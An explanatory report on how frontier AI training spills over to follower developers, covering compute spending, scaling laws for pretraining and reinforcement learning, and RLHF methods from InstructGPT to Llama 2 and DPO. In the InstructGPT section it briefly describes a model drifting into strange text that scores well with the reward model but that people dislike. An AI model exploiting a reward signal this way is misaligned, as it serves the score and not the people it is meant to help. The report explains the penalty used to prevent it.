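# Published research and demonstrated feasibility as spillovers from frontier AI training runs

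## What can followers learn from a frontier training run?

Spillovers from frontier AI training are the benefits that other companies get from a frontier developer's work on large AI models without paying for it. A frontier developer is a company whose best models are among the most capable at the time, such as OpenAI and Anthropic today. A follower is a developer that reaches a capability after another has shown it. Developers can switch roles. For example, Google researchers invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and Google later followed OpenAI in building models that reason step by step before they answer.

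Followers learn partly from a leader's published methods and partly from its results alone. Once a company has demonstrated a capability, everyone else knows it can be achieved, even if the company doesn't disclose how. This public knowledge is called demonstrated feasibility. How much followers gain from published methods and demonstrated feasibility matters for how long a lead in AI lasts and whether secrecy can lengthen it.

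### What a training run is

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The function's output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run repeats that step across an enormous body of text.

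Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for working out the corrections. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released four years later, the research group Epoch AI estimates between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 to 160 times as much as GPT-3.

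The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. The resulting model continues a passage fluently but may answer a question with more questions. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model answers and reasons. Developers usually begin post-training with examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a procedure scores it, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a mechanical check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Reinforcement learning with mechanical checks is the main method for producing reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps, before they answer.

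A large run uses a building full of chips for months. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle values give a total of about $400 million to $500 million.

### The search before the run

That sum covers only the final run, which produces the version customers get. A developer also pays for everything it tried first. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of its released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas before committing to them, and models that were never released. Some of these were "derisking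 runs", which are trials that prepare for the final run.

The $5 billion figure is uncertain. It comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. The documents also spread $1 billion a year of research compute costs over "multiple years", and Epoch AI had to guess that this meant two. Spending also understates final runs' share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between failed jobs and debugging. Still, even if final runs' share of spending were five times the estimate, it would be only about half. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent less than a quarter of their research compute budgets on final runs.

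A smaller final run does not necessarily make a model cheaper to develop. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks its total development probably used more, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Spending has grown since then. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of that year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Neither figure separates final runs from experiments.

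A follower who knows what worked can skip some of the search. Suppose eight designs look plausible, a fair test of each costs $10 million, and at most one works. The leader may spend $80 million and find nothing. A follower who has read the leader's paper spends $10 million confirming the design that worked. A follower who knows only that somebody succeeded must still run four or five tests on average, but it knows that one of the designs works. In this toy example, the published method removes most of the cost of the search, while demonstrated feasibility removes the risk of spending the money and finding nothing. The second benefit is harder to see in a budget, but it may determine whether a company starts the project at all.

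OpenAI's 2024 figures imply that a follower that could skip every experiment would pay about a tenth of what the leader paid. In practice it will pay more, because a setting that suits one company's chips, data and model size may fail on another's, and the follower has to run its own experiments to find out.

### Why knowledge escapes its owner

Economists call a benefit that reaches others without payment a spillover. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) is the classic account of why research produces so many. It treats invention as the production of information, which is hard to sell.

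Information often costs a great deal to produce and very little to pass on. One firm's use of it does not reduce what is available to others, and a firm needs to learn a production method only once, however many units it makes. Information is difficult to sell because any buyer can reproduce it cheaply and undercut the seller. Buyers also cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. A firm can only partly keep information in-house. Arrow observed that productive use of information is "bound to reveal it, at least in part", and that workers take it with them when they change firms.

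Patents help, but only with some uses of a discovery. Arrow's example is a metal that turns out, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. A patent might make users of that metal pay. But another inventor may hear the news and start testing chemically related metals, which also uses the discovery, in a way no patent office could track or price. The example fits AI closely because the second inventor, without copying anything, gained a reason to look in a particular place.

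Imitators may pay less than inventors, and inventors, who foresee this, may invest less than the research is worth to society. Arrow expected this shortfall to be worst for basic research, whose only output is an input to other research. He did not conclude that firms should guard their knowledge better, because once knowledge exists, society gains most if everyone can use it free of charge. A firm that keeps its discovery to itself deprives others who could have used it. Rewarding inventors therefore conflicts with spreading their inventions, and Arrow looked to governments and other nonprofit funders to pay for research instead.

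Anthropic's research bill does not refute him, because his claim is about how actual spending compares with an ideal, not whether it is large. The bill does suggest that spillovers are incomplete and that a leader expects to keep enough of the reward to justify the spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likewise argues that if copying spared followers the entire cost of experiments, frontier developers would have much less reason to pay for them.

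Arrow's ideal also counts each further use of an invention as a gain, which not everyone accepts for AI. In his 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier treats the spread of AI methods as a possible source of catastrophic risk and on balance welcomes more secrecy among leading developers.

### The routes from leader to follower

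A leader can publish its methods in a paper or technical report. Even if it publishes no methods, it can show what is feasible by announcing a result or releasing a product. It can also release weights and code, so that others start from the finished model. Customers can query the model and train their own on its answers, which is called distillation. (In its original, stricter sense, distillation meant training on the teacher model's full set of probabilities for each token, which a customer who sees only text does not get.) Employees who leave for rivals take tacit knowledge with them, which is practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as how to tell early that a run is going wrong. Researchers also gossip, documents leak, and someone may steal the weights or code.

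This report is about published methods and demonstrated feasibility, but it also covers other routes because they are hard to separate from these two. When a follower catches up, outsiders see the new model and its test scores, and several routes could have led there. Denain and Wu considered MiniMax, which devoted a larger share of its research compute to final runs than OpenAI did. One would expect this of a company that learned from the frontier which ideas work and so needed fewer experiments. It also fits Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to use as training data.

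Even the two main routes, published research and demonstrated feasibility, can be hard to separate. In late 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs, and within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close. DeepMind had not yet published its paper, but the team had more to go on than AlphaFold 2's results. As Epoch AI notes, it already knew the outline of the design, though not the specific architecture or the details of training.

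Theft is the hardest to assess because thieves try to hide it. Rethink Priorities left espionage and leaks by staff out of its case studies because they did not seem to have mattered up to 2022, but that judgement could only take into account the cases that had come to light.

Leaders also learn from followers. Epoch AI points out that leading companies read the academic literature and study rivals' open models, and that researchers move to richer laboratories as well as away from them. Spillovers narrow the gap only if followers gain more from leaders' work than leaders gain from followers' work.

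### Four ways a method spreads

However the knowledge travels, a follower can end up with a leader's method, or something equivalent, in several different ways. Rethink Priorities distinguishes four:

- In open publication, the people who made something put it, or allow others to put it, where anyone can get it. The research collaboration BigScience did this in 2022 with the weights of BLOOM, a language model about the size of GPT-3.
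- In replication, a follower trains a model from scratch with the same architecture as an existing one and gets nearly the same performance (Cottier allowed a difference of 2% on the same tests). Meta's OPT-175B, from May 2022, was a deliberate replication of GPT-3.
- In incremental research, a follower makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a result as good or better. DeepMind's Gopher, a larger model along the same lines as GPT-3, outperformed it.
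- In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same idea independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus.

The categories matter most for judging what would have happened otherwise. Withholding a paper would have delayed a follower that replicated the published method, but it would have changed little for one that was about to find the method anyway. The two cases can look identical to outsiders, who see one company announce a capability and another match it some months later, but can't see the second company's internal records, which would show how it got there.

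Independence is also a matter of degree. Two groups that arrive at the same idea have usually read the same earlier papers, and Arrow took simultaneous inventions as a sign of how much new knowledge depends on old. Two groups may therefore make the same discovery without using each other's latest work while still relying heavily on earlier research they had both read. Rethink Priorities found no significant role for multiple discovery in the development of models resembling GPT-3. Until OPT-175B appeared, developers usually obtained such models through incremental research.

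## What did published scaling laws let followers do?

The costliest decision in pretraining is how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 published scaling laws for making this decision. These formulas predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the training compute. A developer fits one to small, cheap runs and uses it to plan a large one.

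### How small runs forecast a large one

Pretraining reduces a model's loss, a measure of error that is high when the model gives little probability to the tokens that come next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven. No model can reach a loss of zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

A model's loss depends mostly on its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so total compute is C = 6ND, and a model twice as large can train on only half as much text with the same compute.

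To fit a scaling law, a developer trains small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, records the final loss of each, and plots loss against compute on logarithmic axes. The lowest losses at each compute budget fall close to a straight line, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same percentage. The developer fits a formula to the points and checks it against larger runs left out of the fit. It then uses the formula to find the model size (N) and amount of text (D) that give the lowest predicted loss at its full budget, and trains that one model.

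A scaling law lets a developer forecast roughly what loss a large training run will reach before committing chips to it. Without a law, the developer has to start the run unsure of the result, and few developers could afford to train ten models like DeepMind's Gopher, which took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and keep the best. The runs used to make a forecast need far less compute. In one of DeepMind's methods, the largest used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half a percent of Gopher's total. The forecast is also useful during the large run, because a loss higher than predicted gives the developer reason to look for a fault.

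The forecast covers only the loss. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, caution that loss and task performance do not always move together, so a developer can predict the loss well and still be surprised by what the model can do.

### OpenAI's advice to build bigger

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020). When data and compute were plentiful, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. When compute was divided optimally, using ten times as much cut the loss by about 11%. These trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of deviation.

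Followers could also stop worrying about the shape of the network, which hardly affected its loss. With the total number of parameters fixed, a wide network of 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Nor did developers have to finish every experiment, because the early part of a training curve roughly predicted the rest.

The advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data had the most influence. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make its model more than five times as large and train it on less than twice as much text. Large models learned more from each token, so the most efficient use of compute was to train a very large model and stop long before it had learned all it could.

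OpenAI released GPT-3 four months later. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Other developers then built larger models but trained them on about the same amount of data. AI21 Labs trained Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind used the same number of tokens for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on only 270 billion tokens.

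### DeepMind's correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that all of these models were much too large for the compute used to train them. They had trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data.

- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss, and fitted a line through the winners.
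- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and spent each budget on models of many sizes. Small models got a lot of text and large ones little. Loss was high at both extremes and lowest somewhere between, so each budget had a best size, and the best sizes followed a line that they could extend.
- They fitted a single formula for the loss to all the final results.

The formula is

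L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model with unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

All three methods led to roughly the same conclusion, that model size and data should increase in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow by a factor of about 3.2. The first two methods also put the best ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter, which became a widely used rule of thumb. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and by this rule a model of its size needed around 4 trillion tokens.

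Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement with OpenAI to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and a model performs best when the decline ends at about the same time as the training data. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and treated a model's performance partway through a long run as the result of a shorter one. The learning rate was still high at those points, which made short runs look worse than they were and distorted the estimate of how the best amount of data grows with compute. Kaplan's team also used smaller models than Hoffmann's, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

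DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It also did better on all but four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. Its smaller size also made it cheaper to run.

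The comparison did not isolate the effect of model size and data, because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes) and stored its weights at higher precision. These changes lowered the loss in smaller tests. But DeepMind compared the two recommendations directly at 10²¹ FLOP, and the smaller model with more data performed better there as well.

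### What GPT-3 could have cost

The published formula makes it possible to estimate what OpenAI's division of compute cost it. GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and its predicted loss is

1.69 + 406.4 / (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00

About four-fifths of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. Adding 1% to the parameters takes as much compute as adding 1% to the tokens. The model that reaches the same predicted loss with the least compute is therefore the one where both additions reduce the loss equally, because otherwise the developer could save compute by shifting it from one to the other. This condition is αA / N^α = βB / D^β. Solving it for a loss of 2.00 gives 15 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

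That saving is smaller than it appears, because the published coefficients are inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of its charts. The published formula fitted those points badly, for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. One sign of a problem was that DeepMind reported a margin of error so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. DeepMind's researchers confirmed the mistake.

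The corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658. The table repeats the GPT-3 calculation with each set of coefficients.

| Coefficients | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 15 billion | 1.18 trillion | 79 | 1.06 × 10²³ | 3.0 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 52 | 1.31 × 10²³ | 2.4 times |
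| Besiroglu and colleagues | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 19 | 1.92 × 10²³ | 1.6 times |

The corrected fit is more reliable because it agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the printed coefficients disagree with both. A follower that applied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have done well, but using the printed formula to allocate its budget would have led it to build too small a model. The corrected fit predicts a loss of 2.04 for the 15-billion-parameter model in the first row, so that model would not match GPT-3's 2.01.

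A 1.6-fold saving still matters on a training run that costs millions of dollars, and followers could learn how to get it by reading a paper. A 41-billion-parameter model would also cost much less to serve to customers.

### Followers inherit the errors too

In training OPT-175B, Meta repeated a mistake that nobody had yet found in GPT-3's design, which was using too little text for the model's size. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, largely followed GPT-3's model sizes and training settings, including a learning-rate schedule that ran over 300 billion tokens, but they had collected only about 180 billion tokens of text, roughly one per parameter. The choice was understandable, because Meta wanted to give researchers a model comparable to GPT-3, and the run, which lasted about two months, must have started before DeepMind's paper came out.

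Le Scao and colleagues fitted their own scaling law when designing BLOOM, the BigScience collaboration's open model. Its 176 billion parameters were not simply copied from GPT-3, although the model is often described that way. They followed OpenAI's approach and, by not matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, reproduced OpenAI's error. For a budget 23% larger than GPT-3's, their law recommended 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, that model would have had a slightly higher loss than GPT-3 despite the extra compute.

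BigScience avoided this because BLOOM had to learn many languages, and the team wanted 300 to 400 billion tokens so that the rarer ones would get enough text. With that much data, the budget allowed for 160 to 200 billion parameters. The team later acknowledged that DeepMind's law would have pointed to about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, but added that it could hardly have trained such a model because it did not have enough good multilingual text.

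Data also limits how far a follower can trust another developer's scaling laws. DeepMind repeated part of its analysis on ordinary web text and on computer code, got similar results, and concluded that its advice did not depend on the dataset. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reached a different conclusion in 2024 after fitting its own laws for its first large language model, DeepSeek LLM. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek agreed that model size and data should grow roughly in proportion, but found that the best ratio depends on the quality of the text. With better text, a developer should use fewer tokens per parameter and put more of its compute into a larger model.

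If that is right, a follower with unusual data should borrow the method and fit a scaling law to its own small experiments. The method has also outlasted the numbers that OpenAI and DeepMind published. OpenAI's exponents and DeepMind's printed coefficients each held up for about two years, but developers still fit laws to small runs and extrapolate to larger ones.

Followers also depart on purpose from the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio is best only for a developer that wants the lowest loss for a given training budget. A developer that expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on far more text, because the extra training costs less than running a larger model for every customer.

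### Laws for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had no comparable public laws until 2025, although leading developers had already scaled it up. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) that OpenAI used over ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for its predecessor, o1. They describe public knowledge of the subject at the time as more art than science. The laws published since come mainly from Meta and academic groups.

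*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, September 2025) came first, from a group that included the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of Oxford. The group trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems and measured the share of new problems that each model got wrong. This error rate fell in a straight line as compute increased, when plotted on the same kind of logarithmic axes as in pretraining. Larger models improved faster, though the advantage tapered off beyond 32 billion parameters. A formula fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn.

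They also found that a developer short of problems can reuse them. Training on the same problems 25 times worked about as well as using fresh ones, but 100 times led to overfitting, where the model learns its training problems too closely and does worse on others.

A month later Khatri and colleagues, most of whom had done the work at Meta, proposed a curve with a ceiling:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

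R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of compute, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling R would approach with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which R has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply R climbs. (A and B are unrelated to the A and B in DeepMind's formula.) The researchers used this shape because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, and because it gave steadier fits than a power law.

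The curve lets a developer judge a training recipe without running it to the end. Many popular adjustments change only how fast a model approaches its ceiling, while a few raise the ceiling. For example, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that lead at small budgets fall behind at large ones, so the early leader may be the wrong choice.

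Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for these comparisons and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000.

ScaleRL contains no new methods. The precision fix and the formula that turns scores into parameter updates came from a MiniMax report, and the baseline resembled a method from DeepSeek. Meta contributed an expensive, careful comparison of ideas that others had published. Because Meta published the results, the next follower can skip that work.

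*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how to divide compute between the number of problems in each training step and the number of attempts at each problem. It recommends more attempts at fewer problems as compute grows, though training on hard problems suffers if there are too few of them. In April 2026 Meta reported that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose by about the same amount each time the number of training steps was multiplied by a given factor. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, fitted the same kind of log-linear trend and found that a model's loss after pretraining predicts how well it will do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. That could help a developer decide which base model is worth the expense, but the evidence on ceilings comes only from models of 20 million parameters, which are tiny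 by current standards.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley (2026), suggests how far followers can rely on these laws. The researchers trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics with some coding. They fitted both the straight line and the curve with a ceiling to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics model kept closer to the straight line, while the model with added coding problems levelled off as the curve predicted. A developer looking only at the early steps could not have told which pattern would follow. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

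These forecasts also reach less far than those for pretraining. DeepMind extended its trend from runs of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to a budget nearly 200 times as large, and Chinchilla's results confirmed the trend. Khatri and colleagues extended theirs by a factor of about two to three, and Cheng and colleagues by a factor of about two. These two groups' laws also start from a given model and set of problems, so they provide no equivalent of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which a follower could apply before running any experiments of its own.

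## What did papers on human feedback let followers do?

Scaling laws helped followers plan pretraining. Between 2017 and 2022 OpenAI also published the main method for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Followers got the procedure, formulas and settings, but not most of the human judgements OpenAI had collected or much of the experience needed to keep training stable.

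### From backflips to summaries

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and for many tasks nobody can write one down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) described a way to learn the score from people. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then maximised its predictions. Earlier work had applied this idea only to much simpler tasks. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

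The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and resembles the chess rating system. If two options have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models that summarised Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from writing longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training among models with 6.7 billion parameters.

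The paper also showed how to manage labellers. In an earlier project, labellers had rewarded summaries that the researchers thought poor. Stiennon's team gave detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback. Its labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another. OpenAI also released 64,832 of the comparisons, which other developers later used.

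### InstructGPT's three steps

OpenAI then extended the method from summaries to whatever its customers asked for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models retrained to follow instructions.

The first step is supervised. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on roughly 13,000 of these examples.

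In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so ranking produces far more comparisons than showing people one pair at a time. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeller preferred, y_l the other answer, r the reward model's score, and log the natural logarithm. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to the others.

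The third step needs no further human answers. The model from the first step writes answers to about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))

π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β, which OpenAI set to 0.02, controls its strength. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on. Without it, the model can drift into strange text that scores well and that people dislike.

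For example, two answers might each be 200 tokens long. The first scores 3.0, but the model has made each of its tokens 1.65 times as likely as before. The logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5, which adds up to 100 over the answer, so the penalty is 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 and the net reward is 1.0. The second scores 2.5, but each of its tokens is only 1.1 times as likely as before, so its penalty is about 0.4 and its net reward is higher, at about 2.1.

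OpenAI added another term to the objective, γ log π_RL(z), where z is pretraining text and γ is 27.8. Without this term, the model got worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The team first tried a larger β, which greatly reduced reward and never fully reversed the decline. Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of it.

### A large effect for little compute

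Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included information that wasn't in the text, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The main labellers had also supplied the preferences used to train InstructGPT, but a separate group preferred it at about the same rate.

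The supervised step for the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, and the reinforcement learning took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the two steps added less than 2% to the compute. This comparison leaves out the reward model, failed experiments and the labellers' pay. Ouyang and colleagues report that experiments and data collection also cost only a fraction as much as GPT-3, but they don't give a figure.

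A follower that already had a large pretrained model could easily afford the compute to train it on human feedback. But it still needed the method, the human judgements and people who could make the training work.

### What the papers left out

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper gave an unusually complete recipe. Its appendices list the learning rates, batch sizes, and coefficients for the KL penalty and pretraining loss, and they describe several failures. A 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable to train, and a 6-billion-parameter one was good enough for every size of InstructGPT. Training the reward model for several passes over the comparisons made it overfit. Followers who read the paper could avoid repeating these failures.

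OpenAI also described how it screened labellers and printed long excerpts from their instructions, including definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless answers and guidance for when these conflict. A careless follower could have missed that the printed instructions come from the final evaluation, where truth and harmlessness usually came first, and that labellers had put helpfulness first when producing the training data.

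OpenAI kept the InstructGPT comparisons and weights private and released only samples of the models' output. Most of the ranked prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions, a source that developers without customers lacked.

Followers also lacked practical experience. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) published the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's summarisation results improved with model size, three and a half years after the original. They had OpenAI's comparisons to work from but still needed to list more than 20 implementation details. Their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, although their larger size made the test easier.

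The delay overstates how hard the method was for a well-funded company, because Meta had RLHF working much earlier. It is better evidence of what outsiders could do with the papers but no experienced colleagues. People then took their experience to other projects. Michael Noukhovitch, for example, later became a core contributor to Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

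### What Meta copied and what it had to buy

In July 2023, sixteen months after InstructGPT, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described Meta's process for training on human feedback at length in *Llama 2*. They complained that this stage of training was "often not transparent or easily reproducible".

Much of Meta's method for training on human feedback came from published work, which it cited. Meta took its basic reward-model loss from InstructGPT and followed Stiennon and colleagues for reinforcement learning. Anthropic had reported that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. It first trained both on public comparison data, including sets from OpenAI and Anthropic, while it collected its own. Meta later saw no harm from the public data, so it kept using it alongside its own.

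Meta still collected more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own. Labellers also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, which allowed a change to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

The margin m is larger when the labeller saw a clear difference. In the earlier example, where the scores were 1.5 and 0.5, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Adding the margin made the reward model more accurate, especially on pairs that differed clearly.

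Other lessons came from running the process for months:

- Meta stopped buying written examples at 27,540, because the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'. It shifted the effort to comparisons.
- A reward model loses accuracy as the chat model changes, so Meta collected new comparisons every week, using its latest models.
- For most of the project Meta did without PPO. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the model trained on that one. Meta added PPO only towards the end.
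- The third version got worse at writing rhymes, having trained only on answers from the second. Bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this.

Companies usually keep such details private, but Meta published them along with the weights of the finished models. It did not release its comparisons.

In Meta's own test on about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called 31.5% of the comparisons ties, which makes the two about even. Meta had caught up with the ChatGPT of the time on ordinary conversation, but the test included no coding or reasoning prompts, and the underlying Llama 2 model was well behind GPT-3.5 on coding tests. Because of published research, Meta didn't have to do most of the work of finding a method, but it still had to pay for the human judgements itself.

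### Stanford removes the reward model

PPO is awkward to run. InstructGPT's version uses four models: the one being trained, a copy of its starting point, the reward model, and another that estimates how much reward to expect. The model being trained must also write new answers throughout. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a developer can use their method, DPO, to pursue the same goal with two models and no reinforcement learning.

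Their derivation starts from the penalised objective that OpenAI had published, without the pretraining term. For any score r, a known result gives the model that maximises it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

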